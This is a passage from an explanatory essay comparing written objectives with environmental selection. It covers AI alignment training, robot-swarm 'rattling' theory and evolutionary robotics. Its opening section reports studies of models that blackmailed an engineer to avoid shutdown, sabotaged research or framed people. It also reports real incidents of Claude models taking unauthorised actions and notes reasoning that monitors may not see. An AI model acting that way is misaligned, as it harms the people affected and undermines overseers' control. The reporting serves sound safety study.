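*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the best evidence on whether teaching reasons works. The researchers placed models in three fictional dilemmas in which an unethical act would help the model achieve its goal: blackmailing the engineer responsible for its shutdown, sabotaging research, or framing someone for a crime. They then trained Claude Sonnet 4 on different sets of example conversations and measured how often it took the unethical option, averaged over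 the three scenarios. They measured the amount of training text in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

| Training examples | Amount of text | Unethical choices |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| An AI in a similar dilemma behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same, with more explicit ethical reasoning | 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million tokens | about 1% |
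| An AI advises a user who faces a dilemma | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

The second row is surprising, because the examples closely resembled the test and all of them showed the right behaviour. Adding the reasons to the examples helped far more. The advice examples worked as well as the largest set while using about 1/28 as much text, even though the user faced the dilemma in them, not the AI. The model trained on them also did best on a broader automated check for misbehaviour.

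Kutasov and colleagues conclude that reasons matter more than demonstrations, but another of their results complicates this. To make the advice examples, they had Claude write an answer and then rewrite it to fit the relevant part of the constitution. Without the rewriting, the rate of unethical choices was 19%, so advice about dilemmas did little by itself. The rewritten answers presumably gave better reasons, but they may have differed in other ways, and the experiment doesn't separate these effects.

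Learned human preferences were also a poor guide in one case in the study. When the researchers used Anthropic's preference model to select examples of good behaviour, training on them reduced unethical choices even less than training on the examples in the second row. The researchers suspect that the preference model was poorly calibrated for such situations. Most of Claude's safety training at the time consisted of ordinary chat, without the tools an agent can use to act on its own.

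In a separate experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs behaving well. Its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't written to address blackmail. In further experiments, the benefits of the constitution documents persisted after reinforcement learning.

Training on cases like the test was less reliable. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained this way, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations very different from the test. The training had the same weakness as a list of criteria, because it covered only the cases that somebody had thought of.

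### Knowing a criterion and acting on it

A model can choose blackmail even when its reasoning includes the ethical objection. In one transcript from the study, a model wrote that using an engineer's affair against him was "an ethical gray area" and could count as blackmail, but then put its assigned goal of serving American interests first. Supplying the criterion against blackmail would not have helped, because the model's reasoning already included it but gave it too little weight.

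Tests of knowledge can therefore give a misleading picture of behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues found that models which remembered the constitution better tended to blackmail less. But reinforcement learning improved the models' factual recall without improving their scores on open-ended questions about values. Even Claude Opus 4.5 gave different answers when the researchers asked what Claude thinks than when they asked "what do you think".

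Real incidents suggest that this problem remains. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) discusses three cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests, and a fourth in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet. The models were running without their usual cyber safeguards. Anthropic blames its own operational security, as well as the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Motivated reasoning means finding excuses for what one is already inclined to do, and a model would hardly need excuses if it had no idea that the action might be wrong.

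In December, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Lindsey, whose team at Anthropic studies what happens inside its models, reports that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is less hopeful than *Teaching Claude Why*, by Kutasov and colleagues, but the two are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues showed that some training carries over to very different situations, but they used older models and a small set of tests. They also warned that their methods wouldn't stop a model from learning to hack rewards in environments that encourage it.

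Developers may find it increasingly hard to tell whether a model overlooked a criterion or overrode it. They could tell in the blackmail case because the model wrote out its reasoning. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and the team is now working on ways to detect misaligned reasoning from a model's internal activity.

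## How did an environment select behaviour in a robot swarm?

Chvykov's alternative to these repairs is to choose an environment and write no objective. His evidence is an experiment reported in *Low rattling* (2021). Chvykov, Berrueta and colleagues put a swarm of small robots in a ring, made them swing their arms in a fixed pattern and recorded which group movements lasted. Nobody gave the robots a goal or scored what they did.

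### Three robots in a ring

Each robot, called a smarticle (short for "smart active particle"), is a row of three links about 5.2 centimetres long, joined by motorised hinges. The outer links are arms that don't reach the ground, so a robot can wave them but moves only when it collides with something. A group of robots can produce complicated motion by shoving each other around.

A small computer on each robot moved its arms through a programmed sequence, which the researchers call the *drive*. In one of the main drives, each robot swung one arm from one side to the other every half second, so the sequence repeated every two seconds. Radio pulses kept the robots in time with each other. The robots carried on with the sequence whatever they bumped into.

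Because the program fixes the arm movements in advance, Chvykov and colleagues treat them as an outside force, or drive, acting on the robots. The robots' *arrangement*, meaning the positions and orientations of their bodies, varies. These arrangements are the candidates, like the toasters in the toaster trial, and the ring, the floor and the drive are the environment, like the thousand kitchens.

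The ring keeps the robots on the table and within reach of each other. Without it, they could push each other so far apart that their arms would touch nothing and they would never move again. That arrangement would be stable but uninteresting, and the researchers used the ring to rule it out. So even this simple environment contains a criterion that people supplied, namely that the robots must keep interacting.

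Each run began with two minutes of random arm movements to shuffle the robots, followed by ten minutes of the drive. An overhead camera tracked the robots up to 20 times a second. The researchers also wrote a simulation, which let them try larger swarms and sample arrangements that the real robots rarely entered. The simulation is deliberately crude; its robots have no thickness, for instance, and the researchers matched them to the real ones only qualitatively.

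### How rattling predicts what will last

The theory begins with tiny particles in a liquid that is hotter in some places than in others. Heat jostles the particles, so they leave the hot regions quickly and collect in the cold ones. In the simplest case, their density at a given place is proportional to 1/D, where D measures how fast they spread out from there. They are therefore twice as dense in a place where they spread half as fast.

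Chvykov and colleagues suggest that a swarm wanders among its arrangements in much the same way. The collisions are so messy that the motion is close to random, but the drive shakes some arrangements far more than others. The swarm should therefore collect in those it disturbs least. The researchers call their measure of this disturbance *rattling*.

To calculate it, they describe each arrangement by a list of numbers, q. For three robots they used seven numbers: two per robot for where the centre of the group lies from that robot's point of view, and one for how well the robots' orientations line up. They start from a particular arrangement, let the drive run for a few seconds and calculate, at several times t,

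v(t) = (q(t) − q(0)) / √t

They divide by √t because random wandering spreads roughly in proportion to the square root of time. The covariance matrix of these values, C, records how much each number varies and how far the numbers vary together. Rattling is half the logarithm of its determinant,

R(q) = ½ log det C(q)

and the prediction is that the long-run probability of finding the swarm near arrangement q is

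p(q) ∝ exp(−γR(q))

where γ is a constant that depends on the system and is usually not far from 1.

The determinant makes rattling respond more to disorder than to movement. Suppose two numbers describe an arrangement, and each has a variance of 4. If they vary independently, the determinant is 4 × 4 = 16 and R is about 1.39. If they move almost in step, with a covariance of 3.9, the determinant is 16 − 3.9² = 0.79 and R is about −0.12. Each number still varies as much as before, but with γ = 1 the swarm is predicted to be in the second arrangement 4.5 times as often as in the first. A group of robots can therefore move vigorously and have low rattling, provided its movements follow a regular path.

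If the prediction is right, it would help anyone who designs environments, because measuring the rattling in an arrangement takes seconds, while directly measuring how often a swarm returns to that arrangement can take a very long time.

### What the drive selected

Three robots settled into a few repeating group movements, which the researchers call "dances". In simulation, more than 99% of the probability fell in only 0.1% of the possible arrangements, so an arrangement in this group was on average roughly 100,000 times as likely as one outside it. Occasionally the swarm broke out of one dance and wandered until it fell into another, so a single drive could support several dances.

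Arrangements with lower rattling were also more likely, roughly as the formula predicts, both in a simulation of 15 robots and in the experiment with three real ones. For three robots, γ differed noticeably from 1. The experiment tested only part of the prediction, because the robots spent most of their time in the likely arrangements and left little data on the others.

Selection required a regular drive. When every arm moved at random, no arrangement was disturbed much less than the others, and the swarm showed almost no preference. The preference was strongest when the drive gave each robot its own fixed sequence of movements. The dances disappeared as the researchers gradually added random arm movements to this drive. They also became very unstable when a layer of light plastic beads under the robots reduced friction with the floor.

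These results complicate Chvykov's later suggestion that we could evaluate designs by their stability in a turbulent environment. In the swarm, turbulence without a pattern selected almost nothing, and useful selection came from regularities that an arrangement could match. Too much detail may also be a problem, because the swarm took longer to settle under more intricate drives, and Chvykov and colleagues suspect that no arrangement would match a drive beyond some level of intricacy.

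Selection weakened as the swarm grew. Five simulated robots still found dances that involved the whole group, but these were generally less robust. Among fifteen robots, only small groups of two to four moved regularly, and their neighbours usually broke them up within about five cycles of the drive. The link between rattling and probability persisted in larger swarms, which fits Chvykov and colleagues' description of their principle as scalable to large collectives, but the coordinated behaviour that a designer would want was lost.

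### Combining two drives

Chvykov and colleagues next compared two drives, A and B, with slightly different arm movements. Most of the dances that lasted under A did not last under B, and vice versa. The researchers predicted that if the robots switched between the drives at random, about once every five cycles, only arrangements that suited both would last. The experiment confirmed this, and the probabilities roughly followed the rule

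1/p(A+B) ∝ 1/p(A) + 1/p(B)

Suppose there are three arrangements, X, Y and Z, where X does well under A, Z does well under B and Y does moderately under both:

| Arrangement | p(A) | p(B) | 1/p(A) + 1/p(B) | p(A+B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.90 | 0.01 | 101.1 | 15.3% |
| Y | 0.09 | 0.09 | 22.2 | 69.5% |
| Z | 0.01 | 0.90 | 101.1 | 15.3% |

The last column is the reciprocal of each sum, scaled so that the column adds up to 100%, apart from rounding. Arrangement Y rises from 9% under either drive to about 69% under the mixture. X does badly because it lasts only until the next switch to B shakes it apart.

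The mixture favoured Y because the researchers switched drives fast enough to interrupt the swarm before it settled. If they had switched so rarely that the swarm settled completely under each drive, the long-run probabilities would have been averages of those for A and B, and Y would have stayed at 9%.

The derivation of the rule is approximate. Because the switching is random, the mixture's covariance matrix is the average of those for A and B. The determinant of a sum of two such matrices is at least the sum of their determinants, which sets a minimum on the rattling and hence a maximum on the probability. The researchers then drop an exponent of 2/γ and assume that the probabilities for A and B are on similar scales. With γ = 1, keeping the exponent would put Y at 76% instead of 69%. The rule gives only an upper bound, but the measured probabilities came close to it.

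The rule lets someone designing an environment combine requirements without writing them down as a formula. A firm that wants toasters to cope with both crumbs and damp could alternate between crumby and damp kitchens, but it must use damp kitchens often enough. For example, if we weight the two terms by the time spent under each drive and give B only 1% of the time, X keeps about 83% of the probability, even though B shakes it apart.

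### When does the rule hold?

Chvykov and colleagues didn't specify exactly which systems obey the low-rattling rule, and they found that they could break it with a specially constructed loop. Strong currents carry the system quickly around the loop without making it leave any more often, so the system still spends plenty of time there even though rattling is high. The researchers regarded such exceptions as contrived.

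Calvert and Randall (2023), in *A local-global principle for nonequilibrium steady states*, put the question in a more precise form. They study *Markov chains*, systems that jump between states at rates that depend only on the current state. The exit rate of a state x, written q(x), is the total rate of jumps out of it, and its logarithm plays the part of rattling. The long-run probability of x is then

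p(x) ∝ h(x) / q(x)

where h(x) is the share of all visits that go to x, and 1/q(x) is the average length of a visit.

If a system visits two states equally often and leaves them at rates of 1 and 100 per second, its visits last 1 second and 0.01 seconds on average. It therefore spends about 99% of its time in the slow state and about 1% in the fast one, as the exit rates alone would predict. But if the two states belong to a larger system that visits the fast state 1,000 times as often as the slow one, it spends ten times as long in the fast state, and a prediction based on exit rates alone would be wrong.

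Calvert and Randall derive a formula for how well exit rates predict long-run probabilities. Let ρ be the correlation, across states, between the logarithm of the probability and the logarithm of the average visit length. Then

ρ = (1 + cr) / √(1 + 2cr + r²)

where c is the correlation between the logarithms of visit share and visit length, and r is the standard deviation of the logarithm of visit share divided by that of visit length. If visit share and visit length are unrelated and visit share varies half as much, c = 0, r = 0.5 and ρ is 0.89. If they vary equally, ρ falls to 0.71. If visit share varies twice as much and tends to be high where visits are short, with c = −0.8, ρ is −0.45, and the states that the system leaves quickly tend to be the ones where it spends more time.

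The correlation can be negative only if c is below −1/r, which is impossible when r is less than 1. So the rule gives the right direction whenever visit lengths vary more than visit shares, which helps explain why it works so often.

Calvert and Randall note that the predicted probability of an individual state can be badly wrong even when the correlation ρ is close to 1. This matters to a designer who cares about every design that lasts. They prove a stronger result for systems that visit all states about equally often. If every state's share of visits is within a factor k of an equal share, every predicted probability is within a factor k² of the true one. For k = 2, no prediction is off by more than a factor of four.

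Not all the exceptions are contrived. In a standard model of ants choosing between two identical paths to food, the correlation drops abruptly from 1 to −1 as the colony grows past about 50 ants. Calvert and Randall (2025), in *Correlation thresholds in the steady states of particle systems and spin glasses*, describe an even simpler case, in which two particles move clockwise around a ring. If the particles speed up when they have more room ahead, the correlation is about 0.97 on a large ring. If they slow down instead, it is about −0.97. In the second case, evenly spaced particles take a long time to move, but they are hardly ever evenly spaced because the particle behind usually catches up with the one in front.

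In *Boltzmann-like occupation of nonequilibrium steady states on dense disordered networks*, Calvert (2026) proves that the rule becomes exact in one broad class of systems, dense disordered networks, as the number of states grows. In these networks, each state links directly to a large share of the others, and the link strengths are random with finite variance. The largest relative error in the predicted probabilities shrinks to zero because so many routes lead into each state that the differences between them average out. The system then visits all states almost equally often, so the states' probabilities depend almost entirely on how long the visits last.

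The robot swarm isn't a network of this kind, because the robots can only move from one arrangement to a similar one. Chvykov and colleagues found in simulations that exit rates remained good predictors on grids where each state connects only to its neighbours, but Calvert's proof doesn't cover that case. The evidence for the swarm is still the measured relationship between rattling and probability.

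The rule cannot be proved for every system. As Calvert explains, an argument by the physicist Rolf Landauer shows that no local property of a state can determine its long-run probability in general, because changes in one part of a system can alter the relative probabilities of states elsewhere. Similarly, a toaster design could be safe and extremely durable and still never be made, because the process that varies the designs never reaches it. Calvert describes a state's probability as its accessibility times its stability, and an environment that tests only stability leaves accessibility to chance.

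### Choosing a behaviour in advance

The swarm experiment shows that an environment can select a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements without a written score, and that changing the environment changes which ones it selects. It isn't evidence that a designer can get a particular behaviour this way. Chvykov and colleagues chose a drive and saw which dances appeared, rather than choosing a dance and building a drive to produce it. They came closest to choosing an outcome with the mixed drive, whose result they predicted correctly. But they described that result in terms of the arrangements that drives A and B had already selected, and nobody needed those arrangements for anything. In the paper's supplement, they say only that engineering drives for desired behaviours may be possible "at least in principle".

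The designers didn't choose a behaviour in advance, so they had no requirements that a dance could fail to meet. The experiment therefore can't test Chvykov's condition that every design that lasts must be acceptable.

The environment selected for stability, which is useful only when people happen to want what is stable. *Generating functionals for guided self-organization* (2013) describes self-organisation as "content free" and gives the example of the Milky Way's spiral arms, which serve no purpose. Stable order can also be a nuisance, as it is for drivers on ridged dirt roads. In *Emergent order from mixed chaos at low temperature* (2025), Chvykov and England suggest that these regular ridges may form because a car's wheel settles into a steady bounce. If so, the ridges come from the same kind of process as the order in their other examples. Chvykov and England propose breaking up this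 order with a more uneven mixture of gravel.

Rattling also depends only on the numbers that describe an arrangement. The robots' motors often jam briefly when the robots are tightly packed. A dance that jams them in every cycle could still have very low rattling if it repeats reliably, and the drive would then preserve it. If the robots' owner cared about wear on the motors, that wear would be an omitted criterion of the ordinary kind, although nobody wrote an objective.

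The selection also differs from natural selection because the robots didn't reproduce or pass on traits. The same three robots stayed in the ring throughout a run, and selection meant only that they spent more time in some arrangements than in others. The experiment therefore provides no evidence about whether an environment can improve a design over generations.

Some other research starts with a behaviour that people want. According to *Intelligent matter consisting of active particles* (2025), Savoie and colleagues explored how a swarm of smarticles following simple rules could perform phototaxis, which is movement guided by light. That work came before the rattling paper. *Programmable self-organization of heterogeneous microrobot collectives* examines how the size of small magnetic disks and the frequency of a magnetic field control how much the disks organise themselves.

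Yang, Berrueta and colleagues (2022) ran the closest later test of rattling as a design tool, in *Emergent microrobotic oscillators via asymmetry-induced order*. They wanted a slow, regular beat to power microscopic machines, so they floated tiny discs on a drop of hydrogen peroxide. A platinum patch under each disc produces a gas bubble, and when two discs meet, their bubbles merge and burst, throwing the discs apart. The discs then drift back together and the cycle repeats. With two identical discs the bursts came every 3.2 seconds, but with eight identical discs they came at random.

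A model based on rattling predicted that a group would be more orderly if one disc produced bigger or smaller bubbles than the rest, especially bigger ones. When Yang and colleagues gave one disc in a group of eight a platinum patch with a radius of 175 micrometres instead of 125, the group beat steadily. They also used the electrical power from such a beat to move a microscopic robot arm.

Here Yang and colleagues named the behaviour first and the theory helped them get it, which is an advance on the swarm experiment. But they wanted regularity, which is very close to what rattling measures, and they got it by redesigning one of the discs rather than by changing the environment. The beat also became slower as it became more regular, and the group of eight beat only once every 14.2 seconds. This suited Yang and colleagues because they were looking for low frequencies, but it would not have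 suited someone who needed a beat every three seconds and had forgotten to say so.

When the wanted behaviour is further from plain stability, researchers usually specify it and search for an environment that produces it. *Probing the Theoretical and Computational Limits of Dissipative Design* (Chennakesavalu and Rotskoff, 2021) fixes a target state and uses reinforcement learning to find external controls that drive a system towards it. It also proves a bound that links closeness to the target with the energy the controls dissipate. *Active Matter as a framework for living systems-inspired Robophysics* (2025) describes similar uses of machine learning, including one that looks for a way to steer particles from one state to another using the least energy. These methods let people choose the result, but they again require a written target, and nothing in the search for an environment favours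 behaviour that the target leaves out.

None of these experiments tested whether the environment left out something that people cared about. A direct test could use a hidden score, as in the puzzle worlds used to study reward hacking. One team would choose a dance and privately list everything else it cares about, such as the group's turning direction and how often the motors jam. A second team, knowing only the dance, would build a ring and a drive to produce it. The first team would then check every arrangement that lasted against its list, and the share that failed would indicate how much the environment had left out.

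## What does testing in an environment catch that a written list misses?

People built good houses for centuries without writing down everything a house must do. Christopher Alexander's *Notes on the Synthesis of Form* (1964) explains how, and its explanation is also a good argument for testing designs in an environment.

Alexander, an architect, describes design as fitting a *form*, the thing a designer makes, to a *context*, everything in the setting that the form has to suit. But this is "a context which we cannot properly describe" (quoted in Nemo's Library's 2009 notes on the book), so he defines good fit as the absence of *misfits*, such as a smoking chimney or a doorway that lets in rain. Each possible misfit has a variable that is 1 if it occurs and 0 if it doesn't, and a form fits when every variable is 0.

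Nobody can write out all these variables in advance, because they depend on a context that nobody can fully describe. But anyone who lives in the house notices a smoking chimney. Dreamsongs' *CA Retrospective* quotes Alexander's observation that departures from the norm stand out, as a man in eighteenth-century dress would today. Traditional builders could therefore keep the usual design, repair whatever went wrong and pass on the corrected version. According to the journal *Buildings and Cities*, modern designers rarely have time for such prolonged testing, since technology and society change too fast. Instead, they form mental pictures of the building and its context and imagine how the two will interact, so they fail to prevent any misfit that depends on something missing from their picture of the context.

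Alexander argues that adaptation succeeds only if it proceeds piecemeal. To see why, suppose a house has 20 features, each either right or wrong for its setting. If a builder can fix each feature without upsetting the others, 20 repairs are enough. If every change can upset everything else, the builder may have to try all 2²⁰ combinations, or about a million. If the features fall into four independent groups of five, the builder has to try at most 4 × 2⁵ = 128 combinations.

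Living in a house also tests its features together. A list of 20 criteria contains 190 pairs, and few people would check them all. Thick walls may pass a test for warmth and small windows a test for security, but together they may leave the house damp, a problem the owners will discover in the first winter. The testing continues after each repair. If the owners replace thatch with tin, noise won't be on their old list of worries about rot and fire, but they will hear it the next time it rains.

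People still play a large part in this process, because somebody has to be bothered by the damp and do something about it. Alexander also didn't expect modern designers to rely on tradition. His own method still needs a list, because it arranges a designer's goals in a tree, with conflicting goals grouped together as far as possible. Essence of Software's *What is a design problem?* notes that most of the book is about this method.

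### How much should a score prescribe?

Researchers in evolutionary robotics have to decide how much to write down and how much to leave to the environment. They evolve *controllers*, the programs that turn a robot's sensor readings into movements. Nelson, Barlow and Doitsidis (2008), in *Fitness functions in evolutionary robotics*, rank ways of selecting controllers by how much the designer must already know about the solution:

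| What the researchers select for | Knowledge needed in advance |
|---|---|
| Matching example inputs and outputs | Very high |
| Prescribed behaviours | High |
| Simple skills first, then harder ones | Moderate to high |
| A mixture of behaviours and results | Moderate |
| Success in gradually harder environments | Moderate |
| Success against other evolving robots | Very low to moderate |
| Final success or failure only | Very low |

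To evolve a robot that avoids obstacles, a researcher could reward it for turning whenever its front sensors detect something close, which prescribes a behaviour. For a robot that gathers objects, a researcher could just count the objects in the nest at the end, however they got there.

In *Evolutionary Robots with On-line Self-Organization and Behavioral Fitness*, Floreano and Urzelai show why scoring results can catch faults that nobody listed. One early project scored a walking robot's controller by how fast and how far its signals oscillated, because the researchers knew which rhythm they wanted. They could instead have scored the distance the robot covered. If a worn wheel makes a wheeled robot veer, a score based on where the robot goes will change, but a score based on the controller's signals won't. Scoring distance risks specification gaming, though, since a walking robot may crawl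 instead of walking.

In Floreano and Urzelai's experiment, a small wheeled robot had to drive over a switch at one end of a box to turn on a light, then stay in a grey area under the light at the other end. Its score was the share of a 50-second trial that it spent in the grey area with the light on. The robot earned no points for finding the switch, avoiding walls or driving straight. Those behaviours still affected the score in that box, because a robot stuck against a wall ran out of time. The researchers chose the box, the sensors and a black stripe that marked the switch. The most successful controllers adjusted their own connections during each trial. They took about 40 generations to match the best score that controllers with fixed connections reached in more than 100.

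Scoring only final success can make the search very slow or stop it from starting. If no controller in the first generation can do the task, they all score zero and selection cannot favor any of them. Researchers call this the *bootstrap problem*, and it is why the brick-stacking arm learned nothing when only a finished stack earned a reward. If one random controller in a million succeeds, a population of 100 would need 10,000 generations, on average, to produce its first success.

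Floreano and Urzelai warn that each extra term in a score can make the search harder, because the designer may be demanding things the robot's body can't do. Nelson and colleagues suggest using a more detailed score until the robots have some chance of success, then scoring only the results of competitions between them. As the robots improve, they become harder opponents, so the designer doesn't have to keep rewriting the score.

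Nelson and colleagues also point out that designers supply knowledge when they choose sensors, training environments and starting conditions. Their ranking doesn't count this knowledge, so an experiment at the bottom of the table may still depend heavily on it.

### An antenna evolved from written requirements

A written fitness function can work very well when people know what they want and can measure it. NASA's Space Technology 5 (ST5) mission needed an antenna for three small spacecraft. The antenna had to send a circularly polarised signal over a wide angle and work efficiently over a wide range of frequencies, a difficult combination. The engineers limited the search to one type of wire antenna and ran two evolutionary algorithms, which represented the antennas differently and used different fitness functions.

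The researchers then built and tested the best antenna from each algorithm. According to *Computer-Automated Evolution of an X-Band Antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission*, both did better than one the mission's contractor had designed by hand.

While the antennas were going through required preflight tests, NASA changed the spacecraft's orbit, which changed the antenna's requirements. The researchers adjusted their algorithms, mostly the fitness functions, and had new antennas in less than a month. NASA approved one of them for the mission.

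The search couldn't account for the new orbit until somebody edited the score. But the engineers knew about the change and what it meant for the antenna, so editing the score was quick. The people who wrote the score supplied nearly all the criteria. The physical tests could expose mistakes in the score, but they came after the search and so didn't guide it.

### Robots that spread their controllers by meeting

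*Environment-driven Embodied Evolution in a Population of Autonomous Agents* (Bredeche and Montanier, 2010) presents a method intended for cases where engineers can't write an objective because they won't know the environment until the robots are in it. The experiment simulated 100 small wheeled robots in an arena with obstacles. Each robot had a *genome*, a list of numbers that set the connections in its controller, and broadcast it to any robot within a short radio range. After 400 time steps, each robot deleted its own genome, picked one at random from those it had received, changed it slightly and started again. A robot that had received no genomes stopped and waited for one.

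This procedure doesn't score robots, but genomes that reach more robots leave more copies. If every robot has five genomes to choose from, a genome that reached ten robots leaves two copies on average, and one that reached three leaves 0.6. These controllers therefore pass on their traits, unlike the arrangements in Chvykov's swarm. In a longer account, *Environment-driven Distributed Evolutionary Adaptation in a Population of Autonomous Robotic Agents*, Bredeche, Montanier and colleagues describe a trial with 20 real robots and explain that selection depends on robots meeting only some of the others. If every robot received every genome, all genomes would have the same chance of surviving.

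For the first 75 generations, the simulated robots needed no food. Then Bredeche and Montanier changed the rules so that a full battery lasted exactly one generation and robots had to collect food to recharge. The number of active robots dropped, then recovered quickly as more robots carried genomes that could cope with the new rules. In 100 runs, the population died out only three times.

After the change, the robots' average energy balance settled near zero. They collected enough food to keep going but no large surplus, probably because gathering food left less time for meeting other robots. A designer with a written score would have had to choose weights for feeding and meeting. Here the arena determined the trade-off, which would have been different if food had been scarcer.

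Bredeche and Montanier still made many of the important choices. They gave every robot sensors for the direction and distance of the nearest food, even while food was useless. They set how quickly food grew back. When a robot ran out of energy, they refilled it so it could receive a new genome. With real robots, somebody would have to do this by hand.

The arena selected only for staying active and spreading genomes, not for anything useful to people. *Combining Environment-Driven Adaptation and Task-Driven Optimisation in Evolutionary Robotics* (Haasdijk, Bredeche and Eiben, 2014) therefore added a written score for the desired job. The environment determines which robots survive, and the score affects which of them become parents. In experiments with 100 simulated robots, this method encouraged the robots to do the job without making them worse at surviving. *Comparison of Selection Methods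 in On-line Distributed Evolutionary Robotics* (2015) reports that this method also did better than the version without a score when robots had to collect several kinds of item.

Combining a written score with testing in an environment seems a sensible response to forgotten criteria. A firm could score its toasters on how evenly they brown, but copy only those still in use after a year in a kitchen. The year of use would test the toasters on some of the criteria the firm forgot to write down.

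### A world without rewards

In *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments*, Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues (2025) used selection without a score on a much larger scale. The team, led by Aaron Walsman at Harvard University's Kempner Institute, simulated populations of more than 60,000 agents on a grid, each with its own small neural network. Agents need water, energy and *biomass*, the material bodies are made of. An agent that has collected enough can produce a child, whose network is a randomly altered copy of the parent's. Agents receive no reward and learn nothing during their lives. When an agent dies, the biomass it was carrying stays where it died.

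On a map with sea on one side and a beach on the other, this last rule had a large effect. In one run, agents that wandered ashore couldn't find their way back to the water and died there. By step 50,000, they had almost doubled the biomass on land, leaving too little in the sea to support the population. The last agent died around step 185,000.

In another run, the researchers gave the agents a compass. Some evolved to walk inland, eat and walk back to the water, and by step 200,000 they had cleared the beach. Bejjani and colleagues call this *mining*, and count it as having happened when the biomass on land falls at least 10% below its peak. They ran four trials for each combination of map size and compass:

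| Map size | Compass: mining | Compass: extinct | No compass: mining | No compass: extinct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1024 × 1024 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| 512 × 512 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| 256 × 256 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| 128 × 128 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| 64 × 64 | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

Agents that failed to return to the water left fewer descendants, even though nobody had written returning as a criterion. The food on land was also partly a result of the agents' own earlier failures, so the problem they had to solve changed as they evolved. A fixed list of criteria written for the first generation might not have covered that change.

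The larger maps had larger populations, which may simply have given evolution more chances. To check, Bejjani and colleagues compared 4 runs on 512 × 512 maps with 64 runs on 128 × 128 maps, keeping the total area and total number of starting agents the same. Mining appeared in all four large worlds, and none of their populations died out. In the small worlds, mining appeared unreliably and many populations went extinct. At least in this simulation, one large environment was a better use of the same resources than many small ones.

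The compass mattered at least as much as the map, and the researchers chose to include it. They also chose how fast energy grew on biomass, the starting amount of biomass, and how much each child differed from its parent. Mining appeared in at least three of four runs over a roughly thirteenfold range of mutation sizes, but with the largest mutations they tried, every population died out. The environment favored agents that went inland and came back, but people had first built a world in which agents could evolve to do so.

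The environment also selected for killing. In some worlds, an agent could attack its neighbours and eat the resources they left behind. Agents that could see nearby squares evolved to attack in only about 1.5% of their actions, but killed roughly three others for every four attacks. When the researchers halved attack damage, attacks became rarer and less deadly, and the population grew. A designer who wanted peaceful agents could also have lowered the damage, but only if she had thought about fighting.

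Walsman told John (2026), in *What Happens When AI Isn't Trained, But Evolves?*, that the aim of the work is to learn what agents and their environments need for particular behaviours to emerge, not to provide a new way to engineer AI systems in the near term.

### Writing survival down as a reward

Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek (2020), in *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning*, note that the fitness function in worlds like this one "is not defined anywhere" and emerges from survival and reproduction. They then define a reward for it and use reinforcement learning to train agents to help their genes survive and spread. Copies of those genes in relatives also count, so an agent gains more from helping close relatives than distant ones.

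The new reward was designed mainly to save computation. In nature, evolution shapes what animals find rewarding, and each animal then learns during its life. Simulating both requires a full round of learning inside every generation of evolution. Evolution alone is also wasteful, because it uses only the outcome of a life and ignores what the agent did at each step. In two simple simulated worlds, agents trained on the new reward survived and reproduced better than agents from a leading evolutionary algorithm. The method works only in simulation, because a program outside the agents must track their genes and give out the reward.

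If a written reward can stand in for natural selection, the advantage of environment-based selection must come from testing designs in surroundings that contain more than the designer thought to list, not simply from having no written objective. The firm with a thousand kitchens could write down "still in use after a year" as its score and catch the same faults, as long as it still tested its designs in those kitchens.

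## What does an environment leave out?

Testing a design for a year in a thousand kitchens can expose faults that no engineer listed, but only faults that matter in those kitchens. A trait that isn't needed there may decay or give way to something else. A design may also come to depend on things in the kitchens that nobody meant to include in the trial. Or the trial may select for a trait that accompanies the wanted one in those kitchens but not in others. Biologists and engineers have run into all of these problems.

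### How selection on one trait moves another

The biologist Russell Lande published an equation in 1979 for the side effects of selection. Stinchcombe, Simonsen and Blows (2014) write it as

Δz = Gβ

Δz is the change in each trait's average over one generation. β lists the *selection gradients*, which measure how strongly selection acts directly on each trait. G is the *genetic covariance matrix*. Its diagonal entries give the heritable variation in each trait, and the other entries measure how much the genes that raise one trait also raise or lower another.

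Suppose a firm breeds toasters that vary in how evenly they brown and how well their shells insulate. Each trait has a variance of 1, and the covariance is −0.5 because designs that brown better tend to have thinner insulation. Households select on browning alone, with a gradient of 1. Then

change in browning = (1 × 1) + (−0.5 × 0) = 1

change in insulation = (−0.5 × 1) + (1 × 0) = −0.5

Each unit of improvement in browning reduces insulation by half a unit, even though no household prefers a toaster that burns fingers. To keep insulation constant, households would have to select for it half as strongly as for browning, and browning would then improve by only 0.75 units.

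The theorem on omitted attributes assumes that all attributes compete for resources. Lande's equation doesn't, so it also allows a neglected trait to improve. In garter snakes from central California, the number of vertebrae in the body has a genetic variance of about 35.5 and a covariance of about 11.4 with the number in the tail. Selection that added one vertebra to the average body would therefore add about a third of a vertebra to the average tail.

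Stinchcombe and colleagues point out that the equation covers only measured traits. A breeder who has never thought of insulation won't have an entry for it in G, so the calculation won't show her if insulation is getting worse.

### Hens that harm their neighbours

*The Impact of Early-Life Cecal Microbiota Transplantation on Social Stress* describes a real example from commercial egg farming. Egg production in a strain of hens called Dekalb XL rose significantly over more than 20 years of selection, but deaths from aggression and related pecking rose about tenfold in birds with untrimmed beaks.

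According to *Shifting the Level of Selection in Science*, breeding from the most productive hens in a coop can lower total production, likely because those hens are also the nastiest, and they peck and cannibalise the others. Suppose a hen lays 20 more eggs a year than average, but her pecking makes each of her eight cage-mates lay 5 fewer. The cage produces 20 fewer eggs because of her, but the breeder keeps her because she has the best individual record.

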